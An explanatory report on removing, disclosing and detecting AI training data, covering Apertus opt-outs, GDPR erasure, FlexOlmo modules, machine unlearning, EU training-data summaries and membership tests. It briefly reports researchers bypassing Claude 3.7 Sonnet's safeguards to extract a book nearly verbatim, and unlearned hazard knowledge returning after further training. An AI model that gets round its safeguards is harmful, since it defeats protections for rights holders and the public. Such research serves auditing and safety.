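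In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss AI company Artificialy estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best US models at its launch. He said that catching up would take more training, computing power and investment, so the gap does not measure how much performance is lost by training only on permitted text. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

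The objection is stronger against the Common Pile than against Apertus. A developer who used only openly licensed text would soon run out of it, as happened with the Comma models. A developer who honoured refusals as Apertus did would lose less than a tenth of the web text at the January 2025 level of refusals, and more if many more websites refused. To measure how losing that text affects the largest models, a company would have to train one twice, with and without it, and few can afford to.

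A company can also offer to pay for text that owners have refused to let it use, as OpenAI did with *Le Monde*. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers paid to license text from Genios, a German press database, with the publishers' permission. This text made up 1.3 percent of the tokens in the first phase of training. The developers published a full account of their sources, but they can release only summary figures for the Genios text, so outsiders cannot read that part of the data.

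## FlexOlmo and machine unlearning: removal after training

The developers of Apertus removed pages whose owners had refused their use before training. Many people, though, learn only after a model's release that it was trained on their data. The developer then has to retrain the model, alter it or withdraw it to remove their data. The law determines which of these steps people can demand, but how far the developer can comply depends largely on how it trained the model.

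### What the GDPR lets people demand

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, and a company must then erase their data unless it has another legal ground for using it. Withdrawing consent helps few of the people in scraped datasets, because nobody asked for their consent. If a company relies on its legitimate interests rather than consent, people can demand erasure if they object successfully. They can also demand it if the company used the data unlawfully or no longer needs it for the original purpose. The right to erasure has five exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair.

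These rules are hard to follow even for ordinary records. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), covers 764 organisations that told 32 data-protection authorities how they handle erasure requests. The EDPB rated their overall compliance as "average". Some had trouble deleting data from back-ups, and others used ineffective methods to anonymise data instead of deleting it.

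Whether the right to erasure extends to a trained model depends first on whether the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, published in December 2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of weights. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could obtain personal data about the people in its training data, either from the weights or by asking the model questions. Authorities apply this test case by case, allowing for any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, but a model trained to imitate one person's voice cannot pass.

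If a model passes, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, as long as that use involves no other personal data. According to the EDPB, this holds even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. Good protection against memorisation can therefore prevent people who objected to the training itself from using the GDPR to challenge the model's later use.

An authority that finds that training was unlawful can still fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB also suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while their data is still easy to remove.

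On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents EU governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, which would write AI training into the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the text would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests and would confirm the right to object. Developers would have to delete sensitive data, such as health information, that had accidentally ended up in their training data. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

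The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the right to object would apply anyway, so confirming it adds no protection. The group also says companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's privacy, whereas Cornelißen writes that companies would still have to weigh the two. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, so the text may still change.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

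The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models built with illegally collected data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived from data illegally collected from Facebook users. In 2021, the FTC gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to delete the models it had developed with illegally collected user data. Deleting the whole model avoids the need to find a particular person's influence in the weights, but the company also loses everything the model learned from lawful data.

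In 2026 the FTC did not use this remedy in a case that seemed to suit it. The FTC alleged that the dating site OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving another company nearly three million user photos. The company, Clarifai, used the photos to train facial-recognition models. The settlement of 30 March bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but the terms the FTC announced do not require the deletion of photos or models.

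On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options were still available.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), it certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and later told Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The deletion came almost 12 years after Clarifai received the photos in 2014. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, so outsiders have only its word that the models are gone.

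### Retraining, in full or in shards

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers describe full retraining without the unwanted data as the "gold standard" of unlearning, because data the new model never saw cannot have affected its weights.

Retraining is difficult because it takes so much computing. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, needed 512 high-end graphics processors for three days to train a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. The computing required grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so retraining the larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, would take about 150 times as much, or well over a year on the same processors. A developer can collect removal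 requests and retrain once for all of them, but then people have to wait.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed to remove data. The developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one small model on each. The models exchange no information during training. In use, the system combines the answers from all the models, for example by majority vote. If a person asks for removal, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained their data.

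The developer also trains on each shard one slice at a time and saves the weights after every slice. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the slice that contains the person's data.

This works well for a single request, but much less well for many at once. Suppose there are S shards and K requests, each for one item in a random shard. One request misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

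S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain out of 20 | Shards to retrain out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 44 | 17.9 | 43.1 |

Forty-four people had opted out of The Stack when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. If the data were split into 20 shards, with a separate model trained on each, removing those people's data would mean retraining about 18 of the 20 models. With 1,000 shards, the developer would retrain only about 4 percent of the models, but each would learn from a thousandth of the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that sharding preserves accuracy on simple tasks but must be combined with other methods on complex ones.

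The guarantee also assumes that people's removal requests do not depend on what the model does, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. But people may ask for removal because of something the model produced. The paper restores the guarantee by choosing each shard independently of the others.

Dividing data at random is a poor choice when related data is likely to be withdrawn together. If a newspaper's articles are spread across every shard, a developer has to retrain the models for all of them when the newspaper withdraws its archive, rather than just the one model that would need retraining if the articles had been kept in a single shard.

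### How FlexOlmo joins separately trained modules

FlexOlmo, which Ai2 released in July 2025, divides the data by owner. It is a mixture of experts, a kind of language model in which several modules share the work and a router chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the modules together on all the data. With FlexOlmo, each contributor trains a module on its own computers:

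1. A developer trains a public model on data that anyone may use.
2. Each contributor takes a copy and adds a second module, which starts out identical to the public one.
3. The contributor trains the new module on its own data and leaves the weights of the public model unchanged.
4. The contributor hands over the trained module, together with a list of numbers for the router, but keeps the data.
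5. The developer combines all the modules into one model.

Each contributor trains a module alongside the same unchanged public model, so the module learns to work with that model and, indirectly, with the other modules. If contributors trained whole models separately, the weights would drift apart and the parts would not work well together. A version whose modules were trained without the public model averaged 38.8 points in tests, compared with 46.7 when they were trained with it.

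Inside the model, each token is represented by a list of numbers, and every module has its own list of the same length. For each module, the router multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. The score tends to be high when the token comes from the kind of text the module was trained on. The four modules with the highest scores process the token, and the model combines their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

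A contributor calculates the starting values of its list from samples of its own documents and refines them during training, when the router chooses only between the contributor's module and the public one. In the finished model, the router also chooses among contributors' modules that were never compared with each other, so Shi and colleagues lower every contributor's score somewhat. A module's score then has to exceed the public module's by a clear margin before the router chooses it.

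To remove a contributor's data, whoever runs the model deletes that module and its list. The model needs no further training.

### Scores with and without the modules

Ai2 trained the public model on web text from Common Crawl and then added seven modules, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The full model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for any one token. Shi and colleagues compared it with the public model on 31 tasks:

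| Test | Public model alone | With the seven modules |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Writing code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |

The average rose by ten points, or about 24 percent, less than the 41 percent in the paper's summary. Some of the gain may come from the full model's size, since it uses almost three times as many weights for each token.

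A smaller test measured how much keeping the data apart lowers performance. FlexOlmo with four modules averaged 47.8 points. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5, but needed twice as much computing. With equal computing, it was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3. A developer who can pool all the data and pay for the extra training therefore still gets a better model, but by less than four points.

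Ai2 trained every module in these experiments itself, without outside contributors, on datasets chosen to resemble private ones. The news articles, for example, came from the web, and the code came from StarCoder's training data. The results show that the method works technically, but not that hospitals or publishers would agree to use it.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. The loss could not be very large, because the public model already scored 76 on news writing without that module. Withdrawing a publisher's articles is therefore unlikely to remove the model's ability to write news.

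Shi and colleagues write that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data. This is true of the simplest version, in which nobody trains the modules together after joining them. The version that scored 52.4 also went through a short round of training on public text that adjusted all the router's lists together, so a removed module could have left a slight trace in the other lists. The developer could repeat that training without the module, which would take 5 billion tokens, or skip the training for all modules and accept an average score of 51.3.

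The guarantee also covers only the contributors' data. Nobody can remove the public module in the same way, because every other module started as a copy of it and was trained to work with it. A website owner whose pages are in the public web text is therefore no better off than with an ordinary model.

### Whether the data leaks from a module

Contributors keep their documents but share weights trained on them, and someone might extract text from those weights. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave the model the opening of each document and had it write ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation matched the original almost exactly.

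| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

The test could detect memorisation, since it recovered 60 percent of the documents in a small dataset from a model deliberately overtrained on them. The researchers chose the mathematics data because it was the smallest set and the module had been trained on it three times, which makes memorisation more likely. They think the results are probably an upper limit.

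A rate of 0.7 percent is about 70 of the 10,000 documents. A textbook publisher might accept that, but a hospital would be alarmed if the 70 documents were patient records. Under the EDPB's test, the risk must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. For private data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the weights. They did not measure how much this would lower FlexOlmo's scores.

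The public model's 0.1 percent represents about ten documents that it completed without ever having seen them, apparently because their openings made the rest easy to predict. A model can therefore produce someone's text without having been trained on it.

### Unlearning without retraining

Most large models have neither shards nor removable modules, and their developers cannot add them afterwards. Approximate unlearning instead changes the existing weights, with the aim of making the model behave as if it had never seen the data. A simple method is to train the model a little further while penalising it for predicting the unwanted text.

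For some of these methods, researchers can prove that the new model is probably close to a retrained one. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all such proofs concern models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog". For models that write text or make pictures, most methods only make unwanted output less likely, which Bogen and colleagues call suppression rather than removal.

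Testers usually judge unlearning by asking the model questions. One common test, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. If the score falls after unlearning, the model may have lost the information, or it may have learned not to give the right answer. The score alone does not distinguish the two.

Further training can reveal whether unlearning removed information from a model or only suppressed it. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model had apparently unlearned information about biological hazards, but could answer questions about them again after the researchers trained it further on harmless, unrelated material. That material had not taught it the answers, so at least part of what it needed was probably still in the weights. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot stop users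 from training them further.

Unlearning can also damage what the developer wanted to keep. The weights a model uses to recall one person's details are also used for many other things, so changing them may affect answers on unrelated subjects. A developer has to test both for remaining traces of the removed data and for new mistakes.

A filter on the model's answers, like the one planned for Apertus, takes little compute. But it has to detect what it blocks, so the developer may have to keep a record of a person's details to suppress them.

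### Why unlearning fits the law badly

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression address different complaints, and that people who call both "unlearning" expect too much. If someone objects that their data was used without their consent, blocking some of the model's answers does little for them, because the developer still benefits from their data. Removal meets that objection, even if the model can still infer things about the person from other people's data.

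If the person instead fears exposure, removal may not be enough. A model retrained without someone's medical records could still infer their illness from similar people's records and details that a user types in. Copyright owners have the same problem. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal photos that showed him.

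Deciding what a request covers is also hard. Someone who asks a developer to remove pictures of them might mean only portraits, or also family photos and pictures where they appear in the background. The developer has to find them among billions of files that are not sorted by person. Lapine's medical photos, for example, did not have her name attached.

This is a strong case against treating unlearning as proof of legal compliance, but the law often requires less than perfection. The EDPB's test allows for an insignificant risk, and the EDPB says that filters and attempts to remove or suppress personal data after training can help a developer justify its use of data. In 2019 the EU's top court let Google hide search results about a person in the EU without deleting the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues themselves expect judges to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps.

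The Council's text goes further and would accept suppression wherever deletion is technically impossible. This is practical for existing models, but it could reward poor planning in new ones, because a developer who mixed all its data together could more easily say that deletion was impossible than one who had kept its data in separate modules.

Bogen and colleagues wrote that methods which guarantee removal were not widely usable for generative models. Seven months later, Ai2 showed with FlexOlmo that a developer can remove a whole dataset from a language model with 37 billion weights without retraining it, if the developer plans for this from the start. Bogen and colleagues' doubts still apply to every large model built without such a plan.

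### One person's data, and copies of the weights

FlexOlmo can only remove all of a contributor's data at once. If one patient asks a hospital to remove their records, the hospital can either withdraw its whole module, which also removes the data of patients who were happy to take part, or retrain the module without that patient's records. In Ai2's experiments, training a module took 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed. Retraining is therefore practical occasionally, but not for every request. The hospital could split its data into several modules, but if many requests came at once, it would soon have to retrain most of them, as with shards.

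Only the hospital has the records, so neither the patient nor Ai2 could carry out the removal without it. If several contributors hold a person's data, that person would have to ask each of them to remove it.

Removing a module also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and Ai2 has published FlexOlmo's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to use.

European law offers some help with such copies. The EDPB expects a company that uses another developer's model to check whether that developer trained it unlawfully, for instance whether a court or authority has already found a violation. This puts pressure on companies that want to stay within the law, but it does little about private users or companies outside the EU. A contributor that wants the option to withdraw its data completely would have to insist that the developer keep the weights on its own servers and give others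 only remote access to the model.

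## The EU training-data summary and tests of what a model was trained on

Unlike a hospital that contributes a module to FlexOlmo, people whose work a developer scraped often do not know whether a model was trained on it, so they can hardly object or sue. Since August 2025, to help them, the EU's AI Act has required developers who release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The requirement also covers free and open models.

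### What the template asks for

Developers have to fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, but not the pages that a finished model looks up to answer a question. The required detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
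| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, behaviour and dates, and a list of the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
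| Users' data | The products it came from |
| Data generated by AI | The models that generated it |

Small companies may list the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its kind. If a developer took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A collection of two million books, at about 130,000 tokens each, would fall below it, and the developer could list it simply as "books".

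The list of domains has a larger gap because it covers only pages that the developer crawled itself. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset on the form, so a developer can name it and leave out every website in it. Even if the developer crawled a small blog itself, the blog would probably not be in the top 10 percent of domains that the list covers. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

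In the training-data summary, data from an intermediary, including one registered under the Data Governance Act, falls under "other private datasets". A singer whose choir shared its recordings through an intermediary might therefore find no mention of them in the summary.

Developers also give the total amount of data only in very broad ranges, the highest of which for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Open Future, which had published its own proposal for the template, criticises these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* and says it had asked for precise figures. The Commission's reason is that the exact mix of sources is a trade secret. That is a fair reason to withhold proportions, but it does not explain why website owners should have to guess whether a developer used their sites.

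### Deadlines and enforcement

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. For newer models, the duty applied from release, but the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the AI Act came into force six days earlier. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

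Few developers published their summaries quickly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) The team had found 39 by the first week of enforcement. By early December its tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. The prospect of fines probably contributed to the increase.

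The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies, including companies that had not published a training-data summary, how they comply with EU copyright rules. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

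The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the developer used a particular work. The Law Society of Ireland points out in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* that rights holders still have to prove in court that a developer used their content.

Like Company, which publishes news articles in Hungary, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's top court, among other things, whether training on such articles was lawful. On 3 November, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. The opinion is not binding, but it suggests that a publisher may not get a ruling on whether training is lawful until it has evidence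 that the model was trained on its articles.

### Three summaries compared

The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 all date from the summer of 2026. Suppose a newspaper, which knows that Common Crawl has archived its articles, reads all three:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Named, but not which crawls | Named, but not which crawls | Links to the datasets derived from it |
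| Domains the developer crawled | Types of site only | Types of site, and endings such as .com | None, although the form says crawlers were used |
| Later refusals applied to archived pages | Yes, for bans on GPTBot, "where those signals are available" | Not stated | Yes, for bans in place in January 2025 |
| Licensed data | Refers to "partnerships", without names | Yes, without names | None |
| Grade for transparency | C+ | C | B+ |
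| Grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ | A+ |

The grades come from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) would tell the newspaper that a ban on GPTBot may also have kept its archived articles out of the training data, but not whether the ban came in time. The newspaper also could not rely on the summary's dates. OpenAI lists GPTBot as its only crawler and says it collected crawled data from about March 2013, ten years before it introduced GPTBot and more than two years before OpenAI existed. The period may include pages that someone else collected, but the form puts Common Crawl and similar datasets in a different section.

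Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that ClaudeBot collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. A newspaper could look for ClaudeBot in its server logs for that period, but a visit would show only that Anthropic might have used the page. A novelist would learn that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts", but the summary gives no titles. The phrase probably refers to printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, as the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found it had done with millions of books.

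With Apertus, the newspaper could download the linked datasets and search them for its web address. The Swiss National AI Institute also links to its data-preparation code, although the code for the new version's text was still "soon to come". This openness makes mistakes easier to find. For example, the institute says it excluded share-alike licences but lists a speech dataset as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", and CC-BY-SA is a share-alike licence.

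Apertus's developers had an advantage because they relied on public datasets and had no licensing contracts to protect. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic could have said which crawls they took from Common Crawl without revealing how they filtered or mixed them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although developers are asked to list them on the form. For example, the lab found nothing about the scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, even though Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

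Blankvoort and colleagues drew up 242 questions about a summary, such as whether it names the crawler, and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to the more important questions. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores. They graded the documents and not the data, so a complete but false summary could score well. A developer that says it used only licensed data also has little to disclose, which is how the image company Bria earned an A for usefulness.

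### California's law and the Transparency Index

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to publish what *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes as high-level summaries of their datasets. It covers systems released since 2022, so it reaches further back than the EU rule. Developers must also disclose some information that the EU form does not require, including whether the datasets contain personal information and whether copyright protects any of the data. But there is no standard form, developers do not have to list domains, and the law itself sets no fine and assigns no agency to check the disclosures.

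xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California at the end of December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that the names and sizes of its datasets are trade secrets, which the state may not take without compensation, and that the law forces companies to speak in breach of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

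The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Like the Dublin grades, the index gives credit for disclosure but cannot confirm that a company's statement is true. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that website operators can easily identify when its crawler has visited. Operators can check that claim in their logs, but they cannot check which pages Anthropic kept for training.

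### How a membership test works

If a summary leaves the question open, an outsider can try to test the model. A membership test uses the fact that training teaches a language model to predict its training text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each token on the basis of the tokens before it. The tester can average these into a score, called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

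Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens. The better the model predicts the passage, the lower the loss. In the simplest test, a loss below some threshold counts as a sign that the model was trained on the passage.

Low loss is an unreliable sign that a model was trained on a text, because some text is easy to predict anyway. A model will have a low loss on a standard copyright notice or a nursery rhyme even if it never saw that particular copy. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) therefore proposed looking only at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. An unfamiliar passage usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, but a model trained on the passage should give those words a higher probability.

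The method seemed to work, but the test may have been detecting new subjects rather than whether a model had been trained on the text. The researchers used Wikipedia articles about events before the models' training as examples of training text, and articles about events from 2023 as examples of text the models could not have been trained on. The two groups therefore also differed in date. An article about 2023 mentions new people, products and years, and a model trained earlier will predict these poorly whether or not it was trained on other articles from the same source.

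Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed this difference by using models whose training data was public and comparing passages from that data with passages that the data's makers had set aside at random. The tests did barely better than guessing. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted the texts in several published benchmarks by clues such as dates and vocabulary, without using any model. This worked better than the membership tests had, so success on those benchmarks was no evidence that a test could recognise training data.

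### What stronger tests achieve

A better test estimates how much lower the model's loss on the passage is than it would have been without the passage in its training data. The tester trains many similar models, called reference models, some with the passage and some without. If the tested model's loss is much closer to the losses of the models trained with the passage, the passage was probably in its training data. This comparison corrects for passages that are easy to predict, which have a low loss even in models that weren't trained on them.

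Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried this on models with up to 1 billion weights, trained on text from C4. The tests did clearly better than guessing, but under realistic conditions their AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a random training passage a higher score than a random passage from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A newspaper would struggle to run such a test on a commercial model, because it would need to train the reference models on data similar to the developer's, which is unpublished, and to see token probabilities, which many commercial services do not show.

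Getting a model to reproduce a work can give much firmer evidence that it was trained on that work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. That could not happen by chance, so the model must have learned from the book or from long excerpts from it.

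The method is little help in determining whether a model was trained on works it does not recite. GPT-4.1 produced only 4 percent of the same book before it refused to continue, but this does not show that OpenAI left the book out of the training data. Most authors' books are copied far less widely than J. K. Rowling's, so a model is less likely to have memorised them. Even a complete recitation does not show whether the developer bought the book, licensed it or downloaded a pirated copy.

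### Reading a test result

Suppose a developer trained on 100 of 1,000 works, and a test detects 20 percent of the works used and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The test correctly flags 20 works, wrongly flags 9, and misses 80 that were used. A flagged work therefore has a 69 percent chance (20 in 29) of having been in the training data.

That percentage depends on how many works the developer used, which is what the tester is trying to find out. If the developer used only 10 of the 1,000, the same test would give 2 true hits and about 10 false ones, so a flagged work would have only a 17 percent chance of being in the data. An author whose novel is flagged therefore cannot conclude from the test's 1 percent error rate that the developer is 99 percent likely to have used it.

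A publisher that owns all 1,000 works is in a better position, because it could be confident that the developer used some of them, even without knowing for certain which ones. If the developer had used none, the test should flag about 10, give or take 3. It flagged 29, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea by combining weak evidence from many texts.

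The calculation assumes that the error rate is 1 percent for this publisher's works and that the errors are independent. To check the error rate, the publisher needs similar texts that it knows the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts from the same period. If it uses newer articles instead, the difference in date can produce false hits.

### Planted markers

A publisher that plans ahead can avoid this problem by planting a made-up sequence of words on its pages as a marker. It writes 1,000 sequences in the same way, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it compares the model's loss on all of them. If the model has never seen the published sequence, that sequence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend this kind of test in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained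 On Your Data* (2024), because the random choice makes the chance of a false alarm known in advance.

But the model also has to learn the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) put such sequences into the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length sequences that appeared 100 times. Long sequences repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of about 0.75, better than the ordinary tests but still far from certain. Developers usually remove duplicate text, which could remove the markers too. Larger models tend to memorise more, so markers may work better on them.

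Markers can't help with pages that a developer collected before the publisher added markers. Publishers also have to hide the markers from view without confusing people who use screen readers. If another site copies a marked article, a positive test does not show which site the developer took the article from.

### Matching output to training text

When the training data is public, people can check directly whether it contains a particular text. OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches several trillion tokens of training text for passages that also appear in a model's answer. The search takes seconds because Ai2 has indexed every position in the text and sorted the positions alphabetically by the words that follow, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, highlights them in the answer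 and shows the training documents that contain them.

If the published data is what Ai2 used, a match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear in hundreds of other documents, and the model might have produced it without training on any of them. FlexOlmo's public model, for example, completed a few mathematics documents that it was not trained on.

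The tool can also miss an article that influenced an answer, because a model can learn a fact from the article and state it in different words. To test whether a document mattered, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers, or use a method that estimates the result.

A rights holder can also search the Common Pile because its text is public, but outsiders have no access to the training text of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

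### Proofs of training data

A developer could also prove what it trained on without publishing the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how a verifier could check a developer's account of its training:

1. The developer computes a hash of each piece of training data and records the order in which the model will see them. It also commits in advance to the random numbers used in training.
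2. During training it regularly saves the model's weights, as a checkpoint, and records a hash of each one.
3. The verifier picks some stretches of training, each from one checkpoint to the next, and asks for the data and the checkpoint at the start.
4. The verifier checks these against the hashes, repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The hashes stop the developer from swapping the data after learning which stretches of training the verifier has chosen. If the developer secretly trained on other text during one of those stretches, the verifier's result should differ from the saved checkpoint.

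Another check requires less computation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint predicts the data listed for the latest stretch of training better than the data listed for later stretches. If it does not, the developer's list is probably false.

How much of a training run a verifier has to repeat depends on how much the developer might be hiding. Suppose the run is divided into 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 10 at random. If the developer lied about 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If it lied about only one, the chance is 1 percent. Repeating random stretches is therefore likely to expose the secret use of a huge archive but will probably miss a few pirated books.

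The amount of computing is manageable. Repeating 1 percent of the training of Ai2's model with 7 billion weights would take the same 512 graphics processors about 45 minutes. For a model the size of the larger Apertus, it would take four to five days. Each checkpoint of the smaller model, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, would take up roughly 80 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them would need about 80 terabytes of storage.

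Two graphics processors can round the same calculation differently. These small differences grow over many training steps, so an honest developer's checkpoint may not match the verifier's exactly. If the verifier accepts small mismatches, a dishonest developer has some room to hide changes. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exact matches on different types of processor by recording how the developer's machine rounded its results. They showed this on models with up to 117 million weights, which is very small for a language model.

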